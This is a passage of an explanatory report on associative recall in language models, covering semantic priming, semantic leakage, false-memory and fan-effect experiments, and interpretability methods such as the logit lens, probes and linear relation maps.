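# Associative recall in language models: whether naming one thing activates related knowledge

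## What does it mean for a model to recall something the prompt does not mention?

Associative recall in a language model is the activation of knowledge that the prompt neither states nor requires. For example, a competent model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". It doesn't need to recall that Merkel was chancellor of Germany for sixteen years, holds a doctorate in quantum chemistry and grew up in East Germany, but it might activate some of these facts anyway. The same question arises for a bare noun, such as whether "shark" activates "ocean", and for a description, such as whether "the animal that spins webs" activates "spider".

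A model's weights are numbers fixed by training, while its activations are numbers it computes afresh each time it processes a text. A prompt activates a fact stored in the weights when that fact leaves a trace in the activations. A stored fact about Merkel can leave a trace only on some prompts, or on none.

### From prompt to next word

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied two small and now old models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose vocabularies hold about 50,000 tokens each. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long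 list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The study's version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-J has 28.

A layer adds to the vector at each position and leaves the old content in the sum. The running total is the residual stream. If we leave out some normalisation steps, a layer does this:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the layer's attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It computes how much each position should take from itself and from every earlier position, and adds up the results. The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It has no access to other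 positions, so anything it adds about Merkel has to come from its weights and the vector already at that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, known as the next-token distribution. For the Merkel prompt, a model that has learned the fact gives "German" a high probability. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs through the layers again.

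Attention at each token covers only that token and the text before it. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model therefore computes the vector at "Merkel" without using the words "mother tongue". If that vector carries information about chancellors or chemistry, those words cannot be the reason. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they come first and may have influenced the vector at her name. Both prompts have the same answer, but finding related information at the name is clearer evidence of unprompted recall in the first prompt.

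### Entity, relation, attribute

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses subject, relation and object, and defines factual recall as producing the right object from internally stored associations when the prompt gives the subject and relation. Geva and her co-authors call the object an attribute. This report calls Angela Merkel the entity, mother tongue the relation and German the attribute. A cue is any word or phrase in the prompt that may trigger recall, and it can be an entity or an attribute ("spins webs"). An unmentioned attribute belongs to the cue but does not appear in the prompt. "German" fits this definition, but it is the answer to the prompt, so the interesting cases are unmentioned attributes that are not the answer.

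Recall here means drawing on parametric knowledge, which is stored in the weights during training. If the prompt began "Angela Merkel, a trained scientist," a trace of "scientist" in the activations would show only that the model had processed its input.

Evidence suggests that naming an entity can bring up attributes the prompt doesn't ask for. Geva and colleagues took the vector at the last token of an entity's name, late in the network, and scored it against the vocabulary as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For "Joe Montana", at layer 22 of GPT-J, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two are not attributes of Sukarno, but they belong to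 the same part of the world and perhaps appear in similar passages. As tokens on a list, they are loose associations. If GPT-2 had written that Sukarno governed from Bangkok, that would have been a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. These are a few illustrative cases from two models, and the mechanism differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that GPT-type models rely heavily on early MLP sublayers for stored facts, while models of the Qwen family concentrate them more in attention.

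"Associative recall" also has a separate meaning in machine learning. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, use it for retrieving something given earlier in the same context. For example, a model reads that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen and must later answer where she left it. Their synthetic version of the task pairs keys and values at random so that no model can have memorised the pairs in training. This deliberately excludes the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, which is the knowledge that matters here.

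### Spreading activation, and how far the analogy goes

The idea that one concept brings up its neighbours comes from psychology. Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus gave it its best-known form in 1975, with a model of human memory in which concepts are nodes in a network and links join the related ones. As den Heyer and Briand (1986), in *Priming Single Digit Numbers*, summarise the model, a concept that a word has activated becomes a source from which activation spreads to nearby concepts. The activation weakens as it travels. In a simple computer version, node $j$ receives from its neighbour $i$ the product of $i$'s activation, the strength of the link and a decay factor $D$:

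$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + A_i \, W_{ij} \, D$$

Suppose "shark" starts with an activation of 1, its link to "ocean" has strength 0.8, and $D$ is 0.5. Then "ocean" receives 0.4. If "ocean" has a link of strength 0.5 to "tide", "tide" receives 0.1. Anderson (1983) described how a node with many outgoing paths sends less activation down each one, so retrieval takes longer.

The classic evidence for the theory is semantic priming. In a lexical decision task, an experimenter shows a person the word DOG and, a moment later, CAT, and the person has to judge whether the second string of letters is a word. People answer faster after DOG than after an unrelated word such as BUS. The effect is small. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, by Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, reports that the Semantic Priming Project, a large study in English, put it at 23 to 25 milliseconds. Their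 own study found priming in a sample of 25,163 people and 19 languages, with some variation between the languages. These results are averages over many word pairs, and earlier reanalyses cited in the paper found that the size of the effect for any particular pair was unreliable.

Mediated priming comes particularly close to the question about Merkel. The prime and the target are related only through a third word that the participant never sees. For example, "lion" speeds up responses to "stripes", presumably by way of "tiger". *Depth of spreading activation revisited* (McNamara and Altarriba, 1988) reported the effect in lexical decisions. Earlier experiments had found it only when people read the target aloud.

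Priming doesn't prove that activation spreads. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews two other explanations. People may use the prime to guess the target, which by one estimate takes about 300 milliseconds. Or they may notice after reading the target that the two words are related, and take this as a hint that the target is a real word. Researchers also disagree about whether each concept has its own node in a network. In "distributed" models of memory, a concept is a bundle of features (fur, a tail, four legs), and "cat" makes "dog" easier to recognize because their bundles overlap.

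That last picture fits a transformer better than the one Collins and Loftus drew. GPT-2 has vectors rather than a built-in "Merkel" node linked to "chancellor". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model's vectors as composites of simpler vectors that stand for particular concepts. Two concepts can therefore become active together because one triggered the other or because their vectors already overlap. An experimenter who sees "ocean" become active after "shark" can't tell which happened from that alone.

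The analogy is also loose about time. In the psychological theory, activation travels around a network and may return to where it started. Within a single pass of a transformer, information moves only from the first layer to the last. There is no reaction time to measure either, because GPT-2 goes through the same 48 layers whether the next word is obvious or bizarre, so studies of priming in models have to look at probabilities or activations instead. "Spreading activation" is therefore a borrowed name when people apply it to language models, and whether it fits has to be tested. If the analogy is more than a figure of speech, close associates should come up more strongly than distant ones, and an entity with many associates should perhaps bring up each of them less.

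### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a model "has activated" an unmentioned attribute rest on quite different kinds of observation, and arguments about them often come down to someone treating one kind as another. There are four:

1. The attribute is *decodable*. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train for the purpose, can read it from the model's activations.
2. The attribute is *prominent*. It ranks high in a general readout that nobody trained to find that attribute, such as a lens, which turns an intermediate vector into a ranked list of tokens.
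3. The attribute is *causal*. When researchers change it inside the model, the output changes.
4. The attribute is *stated*. It appears in what the model writes.

A probe might recover "Germany", which the Merkel prompt does not mention, from a faint signal in the vector at her name, because it has learned from many other politicians and countries. To be prominent, "Germany" has to outrank nearly all of some 50,000 other tokens without that help, and it may well not. Geva and colleagues studied cases where the attribute the model was about to give as its answer ranked first in an attention sublayer's output. In the vector at the entity's name, the same attribute ranked about 1,000th on average. Attention could extract it, but a person reading the vector's top fifty tokens would have missed it.

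Even if "Germany" ranks near the top, the model may get "German" from a direct association between Merkel and her language, without using the country. An experimenter could test this by replacing the "Germany" part of the vector with a "France" part and checking whether the answer changes to "French". If the answer stays the same, the "Germany" part had no effect on it, despite its high rank. The swap must leave "German" itself unchanged, which could be difficult because the vectors for "Germany" and "German" probably overlap.

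A concept's effect can also depend on what the model has to do with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the researchers added a vector for "lightning" to the activations over the user's message. The message told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

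If the swap works and the answer becomes "French", then "Germany" was causal in the original run, even though the model's one-word answer wasn't "Germany". What a model has active can differ much more than this from what it writes. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top token in their lens across a range of layers, but the model still finished the word with "edly".

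The four grades don't form a ladder, because an attribute can be causal without being prominent. The same researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model answered with the adjective "unacceptable", so the part of speech had evidently shaped its answer. But neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When they asked instead which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. The absence of an attribute from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

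## Does naming one thing change what the model says about related things?

Naming one thing usually makes related words more likely in a model's output, but it's harder to say why. In experiments on outputs, researchers change the prompt and examine the text or probabilities the model produces. They don't need access to the model's activations, so they can run these experiments on systems such as GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

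### Measuring priming with probabilities

Even the tokens a model doesn't write have probabilities, so researchers can detect effects too small to change the text. They usually convert the probability of a word $w$ into its surprisal, the negative logarithm:

$$S(w) = -\log P(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits and rises by one bit each time the probability halves.

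To test for priming, an experimenter measures the surprisal of the same target word after an unrelated prime and after a related one, and takes the difference. Suppose the sentence "Through the window they saw the" follows the single word "shark" in one prompt and "stapler" in another. With invented numbers, the model might give "ocean" a probability of 0.08 after "shark" and 0.02 after "stapler":

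$$-\log_2 0.02 - (-\log_2 0.08) = 5.64 - 3.64 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

"Shark" has made "ocean" four times as likely, even though the model may well write "garden" both times. The target word has to stay the same because "ocean" is more common than, say, "reef", and comparing different targets would confuse the effect of priming with that of word frequency.

In an early study of this kind, *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) asked whether GPT-2's surprisal contains something like spreading activation. They used brain recordings from 44 people who had read sentences with different endings, such as "It's hard to admit when one is" followed by "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". "Incorrect" and "lonely" are both unusual endings, but "incorrect" is close in meaning to the expected ending, "wrong". Unusual endings related to the expected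 one produced a smaller N400, a brain response that grows when a word is harder to process, than unrelated ones did. GPT-2's surprisal predicted this difference, but the surprisal of an older recurrent network, which carries all earlier text forward in a single state, did not.

The researchers then averaged each model's input vectors for all the words before the target and measured how similar the average was to the target's own vector. An average ignores grammar and word order, so this measures only how close the target is in meaning to the earlier words. Similarity and surprisal had a correlation of −0.480 in GPT-2 and −0.200 in the recurrent network, so GPT-2 had the stronger tendency to assign higher probability to words related to the earlier ones. Spreading activation would produce this pattern, but any good predictor should show some correlation, because sensible endings tend to be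 related to the rest of their sentence. GPT-2 was also trained on about ten times as much text, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the models to its architecture.

A more direct test is to change the prime while keeping the sentence fixed. Colombi and Strapparava did this in *Semantic Priming in GPT* (2025), using GPT-4o mini and 250 targets from the Semantic Priming Project. For example, they put either "below" or "postage" before a sentence in which a Ferrari finished six places "..." a Mercedes, and recorded the probability that "above" would fill the gap. In the 127 cases where they had both probabilities, targets were significantly more likely after the related prime. But about 40% of the 500 values were missing, and when they estimated the missing values statistically, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

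Colombi and Strapparava took this as a sign that priming is more fragile in language models than in people. The missing values may be a better explanation. They requested probabilities for only the top 15 alternatives, so a target tended to go missing when the model found it unlikely. If a related prime moves a word onto that list, one of the two values is missing, and the analysis of complete pairs excludes the pair even though it may show particularly strong priming. Estimates of the missing values based on the observed ones would also tend to be too high. Running the same experiment on a model with public weights would leave no gaps.

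### Asking for associations directly

Researchers can also ask a model what it associates with a word. In *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, Kinney prompted two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 to list the relations among 4,988 words from a human priming experiment, then joined the answers into 32 networks, one for each combination of model and settings. In every network, the number of links between prime and target predicted how quickly people had recognized the target. Gemini can therefore report associations that resemble those behind human priming. This doesn't show that Gemini itself exhibits priming, because the prompt asked for the relations.

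Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested whether such answers reflect how the model represents the words internally. They used eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, 5,000 English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. In the free-association task, the model wrote five associates for a cue, 126 times per cue. In the forced-choice task, it picked the two words most related to the cue from each of 313 sets of 16, which together covered all the other nouns. The researchers counted two nouns as similar in behaviour if they drew similar responses, then checked whether the same pairs had similar vectors in the residual stream.

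Forced choice had an average correlation of 0.43 with the internal similarities, and free association had 0.18. Free association therefore matched a model's internals no better than FastText, which reached 0.20. FastText is an older collection of word vectors, unrelated to the models tested, with one fixed vector per word derived from the words that appear near it in text. The internal similarities of the other models correlated much more strongly, at 0.74. Adding both kinds of behaviour to a baseline of FastText, BERT and the other models' internal similarities raised the explained variance only from 56.9% to 58.7%.

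The measure may explain part of the weakness. Free responses come from a huge vocabulary, so two related cues can easily share few answers, whereas forced choice makes the model compare words from a fixed set. A more basic limit is that the instructions tell the model to associate, so its answers can't show what "shark" brings up when nobody asks for associations.

### Semantic leakage

Unrequested associations turn up in ordinary text. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and it continued with "eucalyptus leaves". Koalas eat eucalyptus, but a person who likes koalas has no particular reason to. The researchers call this undue influence of a word's meaning on the output "semantic leakage". GPT-4o also made a man who likes yellow a school bus driver, and a version of Llama 2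 continued a prompt about John, who likes tigers, by giving his father a job as a tiger in a zoo.

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts by hand. Each names a concept with obvious associations, such as an animal, a colour, a food or an occupation, and some use idioms. Each also has a control prompt that leaves the concept out, which for the koala example is just "His favorite food is". The score for a pair of outputs depends on which of them is closer in meaning to the concept:

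$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test}) > \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the control prompt gave "pizza" and the test prompt gave "eucalyptus leaves", the pair would presumably score 1, because eucalyptus is closer to koalas than pizza is. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and should be 50% if the concept makes no difference.

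The researchers ran each prompt ten times, where possible, at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. They computed similarity with three automatic methods, all of which represent texts as vectors. These are the average Leak-Rates that Gonen and colleagues report:

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
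| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 64.9 | 72.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 65.1 | 73.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 71.5 | 65.2 | 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 75.4 | 66.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
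| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

Every rate is well above 50%. As a check, two people who didn't know the purpose of the experiment judged which output was closer to the concept. Their judgments gave a rate of 71.8% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for Llama 3 70B Instruct. On individual prompts, the two people agreed fairly well with each other (rank correlation of 0.68) but less well with the automatic scores (0.39).

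GPT-4o's rate of 71.8% is higher than the share of prompts on which it leaked. If every leak scores 1 and the remaining prompts split evenly between the two outputs, it leaked on about 44% of them. The researchers also picked concepts they expected to leak, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The Llama models tuned for chat or instructions leaked more than the base versions, although the difference wasn't significant for Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific answers, which would favour "eucalyptus leaves" over "pizza", but they haven't tested this. Most Llama models also leaked more at low temperatures. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, so the leaks probably don't come from random sampling.

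Leakage also occurs in longer outputs. GPT-4o wrote a story about a child called Coral that was set in a coastal town and included seashells and dolphins. When a user wanted a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Across stories with 23 different names, automatically measured Leak-Rates ranged from 60.9% to 78.7%.

It's less certain that the influence is undue. People expect neighbouring sentences to be related, and a person continuing the koala prompt might also write "eucalyptus", as a joke or because nothing else connects the two sentences. Gonen and colleagues compared each model with itself on the control prompts, not with what people write. This matters less for the question of recall, because "eucalyptus" wasn't in the prompt, so the model must have got it from its weights.

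### False memories and the fan effect

Association can cause memory errors in people. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure, a psychology test, people study a list of words such as bed, rest, pillow and dream. Later they often claim to remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. According to the theory of spreading activation, each listed word passes some activation to "sleep", until it seems as familiar as a word they saw.

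Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words from eight such sets and then asked whether individual words had been on it. GPT-4.1 recognized every listed word but also wrongly accepted 11.4% of the absent associates ("sleep" and its counterparts), compared with 5.3% of other absent words. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every absent associate. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like effect, but the evidence is weak because the gap was only six percentage points in GPT-4.1 and did not appear in the other two models.

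A transformer has an advantage over people here, because the list is still in its context and attention can go back to it. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage using hybrid models, which have two kinds of memory. Their attention layers keep separate vectors for each earlier token, while their recurrent layers compress all the text into a state of fixed size. The researchers let a model read a list, deleted one of the two memories, then asked it whether the exact word "sleep" had been in the list.

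With both memories intact, none of the six models in this test accepted any absent associates. With the recurrent state alone, they accepted between 29% and 99% of them. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 89% of absent associates but only 1% of unrelated absent words, so it wasn't just tending to answer yes. The results are harder to interpret for some of the other models. Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of the unrelated words when it had only attention, so it seems prone to false alarms whenever part of its memory is missing. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the lowest rate of accepting absent associates, recognized only 48% of the words that were on the list. Models also don't run with a memory deleted in normal use, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the effect.

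"Sleep" may look familiar because the list activated it in the recurrent state, or because the state is a blend of "bed", "pillow" and the other listed words that happens to overlap with "sleep". Another of their experiments makes overlap plausible. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", Qwen3.5-4B, working from the recurrent state alone, accepted "sunlight" and similar recombinations 32% of the time. It accepted them 18% or 5% of the time when only one of the two parts was on the list. The state seems to preserve pieces of words but not which word each piece came from.

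A model that passes a DRM test may still have the association inside it. The intact models scored zero, so their answers gave no sign of the association, but in several of these models it was strong enough to produce a false "yes" most of the time once attention was removed.

Experiments on the fan effect test whether having many associates dilutes a concept's activation, as spreading activation predicts. In the usual experiment, people study facts of the form "The lawyer is in the park". The fan of "lawyer" is the number of studied facts that mention the lawyer. ACT-R, a computational theory of human memory, gives the strength of the link from a cue $j$ to a fact $i$ as

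$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

where $S$ is the maximum strength. A cue with a fan of 20 therefore has a link about 3 units weaker than a cue with a fan of 1, since $\ln 20 \approx 3$. If GPT-4.1 worked like this, it should become less sure of true facts as the fan goes up.

Cao and colleagues tested this with invented names for objects and locations, so that GPT-4.1 had few associations to bring to the task. As the fan rose from 1 to 20, the model's acceptance of true pairs rose slightly, from 97.0% to 98.8%, contrary to the formula. Its acceptance of false pairs, which recombined names from the list, rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The researchers conclude that "global matching" fits this pattern better than spreading activation does. In global matching, a memory system compares a new pair with everything it has studied and adds up the matches, so two names that each came up 20 times look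 familiar together even if they never appeared together. One of the human studies they cite found a similar pattern, with more false alarms at higher fans and no consistent drop for true facts, so the mismatch with spreading activation isn't unique to GPT-4.1.

Both DRM and fan experiments put the material to remember in the prompt. The DRM test still relies on knowledge from training, such as the link between "pillow" and "sleep". The fan test with invented names is designed to avoid such knowledge, so it can inform the comparison with human memory but can't show whether a model recalls each fact about an entity less readily when it has learned many of them. An experimenter could compare entities with few and many known attributes, but famous entities differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

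### What word co-occurrence could explain

Word co-occurrence alone could produce priming, free association, leakage and false recognition. Suppose a program stores only how often each pair of words appears within, say, ten words of each other in its training text, and continues a prompt by raising the probability of words that often appear near the most recent ones. It would raise the probability of "ocean" after "shark", and of "eucalyptus" after a sentence about a man who likes koalas. If it used the same counts to decide whether a word had been on a list, it would wrongly recognize "sleep" after a list containing "bed" and "pillow". But the counts don't record whether koalas eat eucalyptus, avoid it or smell of it.

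Colombi and Strapparava favour this kind of explanation for their own result, and some of the leakage examples also support it. After a sentence about a woman giving someone "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 described an envelope as bright green. After a sentence about a woman getting "cold feet" about speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she hurt her ankle. The idioms are about permission and nerves, so these outputs seem to come from the individual words rather than from anything the model knows about the situation.

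However, simple counts of word pairs can't fully explain this. "Australia" also appears near "koala", but the prompt requires a food, and "eucalyptus leaves" is one. The program would at least have to count combinations of three or more words. Gonen and colleagues also tried prompts that began in Hebrew or Chinese and ended in English. GPT-4o still answered "eucalyptus leaves" to the koala prompt, and human judges found Leak-Rates of 78.4% for Hebrew with English and 70.6% for Chinese with English. The Hebrew word for "koala" presumably appears near the English word "eucalyptus" very rarely, so the association seems to connect something the languages share, not just two strings of letters. It could still be a loose link between koalas and eucalyptus rather than a fact about diet.

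A language model may link two things without representing the relation between them, and better controls can test for this up to a point. Learning the link from co-occurrence doesn't by itself show that the model lacks knowledge of the relation, because everything it knows comes from patterns in text.

One control is to compare words that appear equally often near the prime. "Surfer" might appear near "shark" about as often as "ocean" does, but it isn't an attribute of sharks. If "shark" primes "ocean" more than it primes an equally frequent companion like "surfer", raw co-occurrence can't explain the difference. Colombi and Strapparava recommend controlling for how common and how predictable the target is, and for its distance from the prime. An experimenter could also vary the relation between prime and target. "A shark breathes with its" should raise the probability of "gills" much more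 than that of "ocean", while a program using only pair counts would raise both. Schiekiera and colleagues' FastText baseline similarly helps show how much a model's behaviour reveals beyond what ordinary word vectors predict. Yes-or-no tests need unrelated absent words, like those in the hybrid-model study, because otherwise a general bias towards "yes" would look like false recognition.

Even with all of these controls, outputs don't show when the model retrieved the related knowledge. GPT-4o wrote "eucalyptus leaves" after the words "His favorite food is". It may have retrieved the koala's diet only because it had to name a food, or eucalyptus may have become active as soon as it processed "koalas". The output would be the same in both cases, but the vector at "koalas" could distinguish them, because the model computes it without using the words that follow.

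## How are unmentioned attributes detected inside a model, layer by layer?

The vector at "koalas" usually contains several thousand numbers, and no single number stands for "eucalyptus". In many experiments, a concept behaves like a direction, in that adding a certain vector $v$ to the activations strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens it. Most of the methods below therefore pick a direction $v$ for the concept and compute the dot product $v \cdot h$, which is large when the model's vector $h$ points the same way as $v$. They differ mainly in how they choose $v$.

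### The logit lens

The simplest source of directions is the matrix that a transformer uses to score tokens after its last layer. This unembedding matrix, $W_U$, has one row for each token, and the model rescales the vector (the "norm" step) before multiplying. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

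$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The result is the list of tokens the model would rank highest if the later layers added nothing. Geva and colleagues obtained their tokens for "Iron Man" and "Joe Montana" this way.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4b-pt, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens gave possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

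"Spider" may have been in the vector well before layer 26. The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer as at the output, which often isn't true. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the output directions were (1, 0) for "ocean" and (0, 1) for "tax". Suppose also that layer 5 stores "ocean" as (0, 1), and later layers turn it into (1, 0). At layer 5, the lens would give "ocean" a score of 0 and "tax" a score of 1, so it would report "tax" even though the vector stores "ocean".

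*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier tests of the logit lens. The more layers separate two of a model's internal vectors, the more their statistics differ. The lens's readouts are biased towards some tokens and unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Even where the coordinates match, the lens is designed to predict the next token. After "Angela Merkel", that is likely to be "was" or a comma, so "chancellor" can rank below words that fit the grammar. In GPT-2, common tokens also have an advantage because the last step adds a fixed bonus to each token's score, whatever the vector contains. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found a correlation of 0.656 between this bonus and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing the bonus worsened the median rank of the model's eventual next token from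 43 to 910 at the earliest layer tested.

A third problem, which matters more for associative recall, is that related words tend to have similar rows in $W_U$, so a vector that contains only "shark" may give "ocean" a fairly high score without any recall. One check is to apply the lens to the input vector for "shark", before any layer has run, and count only the increase in the score for "ocean" in later layers.

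The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to fix the problem of coordinates. It trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, so that applying the unembedding to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes it good at predicting the answer early, but it can do that without showing what the vector contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, it can't reveal anything specific to sharks or Merkel.

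### The attributes rate

A list of tokens like "football" and "quarterback" looks convincing, but people are good at finding connections after the fact. Geva and colleagues replaced this judgment with a count. For each entity $s$, they used a standard search formula to retrieve Wikipedia paragraphs about it, split the paragraphs into tokens, and removed common words and word fragments. The remaining tokens form the candidate set $A_s$. They then took the 50 highest-ranked tokens $T$ in the logit lens and calculated the share that belonged to the set:

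$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

If 20 of the top 50 tokens at "Joe Montana" are in his set, the rate is 40%. This sounds high, but words like "career", "National" and "Award" could come from a biography of almost any celebrity. An experimenter can check for this by scoring the same tokens against the set for an unrelated person, such as the actress Meryl Streep. With invented numbers, the counts might look like this:

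| Top 50 tokens at | In Montana's set | In Streep's set |
|---|---|---|
| "Joe Montana" | 20 | 16 |
| "Meryl Streep" | 15 | 21 |

On average, 41% of each person's tokens match their own set and 31% match the other person's, so only the difference of 10 percentage points is specific to the entity. The second row is needed because a person with longer Wikipedia paragraphs has a larger set, which matches more tokens from any list. A set of 5,000 tokens would match 10% of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, while a set of 500 would match 1%.

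The right control depends on the question. Using Streep's set as the control removes the general vocabulary of biographies but leaves "football" and "NFL". Another quarterback's set would remove most of those words too, leaving knowledge about Montana himself. Geva and colleagues compared the entity's last token with other positions in the same prompt. This can show that related words are concentrated at the name, but comparison with an unrelated set better tests whether they are specific to that entity.

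The count also includes words that aren't true attributes of the subject. If a paragraph about Sukarno mentions a trip to Bangkok, "Bangkok" is in his set of attributes. And because the method uses the logit lens, a rate that rises through the layers could mean either that the layers are adding attributes or that the lens decodes them better in later layers.

### Probes and relation maps

A probe doesn't depend on the output coordinates, because it learns its direction from examples. To look for nationality, a researcher collects vectors at the names of many people, labels each one "German" or "not German", and trains a classifier at one layer:

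$$P(\text{German} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The researcher can repeat this at every layer and plot the accuracy.

A probe may reach high accuracy by memorising which names go with which label, rather than by detecting something the model has learned. It can do this because a vector with thousands of numbers contains plenty of detail that identifies a name. Researchers use control tasks to measure this memorisation. They give each name a random label, train the same kind of probe on some sentences that contain the names, and test it on other sentences with the same names. The language model can't have learned the random labels, so any accuracy above chance comes from memorisation. If a probe reaches 92% on nationality and 80% on random labels, its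 advantage is 12 points. A simpler probe with 88% and 55% would be better evidence that the model encodes nationality, because its advantage is 33 points.

Testing the probe on names it has never seen prevents it from succeeding by memorisation, but the names can still hint at the attribute. Someone called Jürgen is probably German, whether or not the model knows who he is. A probe trained on the input vectors of the same names would measure much of this effect, since those vectors contain the tokens but no recalled facts about the person. Recall becomes more plausible if accuracy rises well above this baseline in later layers, particularly for people whose names don't hint at the attribute.

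Varying the prompts helps separate a concept from the words around it. To make a direction for a concept such as China, Gurnee and colleagues (*Verbalizable Representations*) averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. A direction made from only one kind of clue might have represented that clue instead. They then subtracted the average over all the concepts in the test from each concept's average.

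Linear relation maps look for the attribute itself rather than a yes-or-no label. They rely on a Jacobian, which is a table of derivatives. It records how much each number in an output vector changes when each number in an input vector changes slightly. Let $F(s)$ be the vector from which the model would predict the answer to "which instrument does this person play?", given the entity's vector $s$. Near an example musician $s_i$ with Jacobian $J_i$,

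$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i (s - s_i)$$

Averaging this over a handful of musicians gives one map for the whole relation:

$$F(s) \approx W_r s + b_r, \qquad W_r = \text{mean}(J_i), \quad b_r = \text{mean}(F(s_i) - J_i s_i)$$

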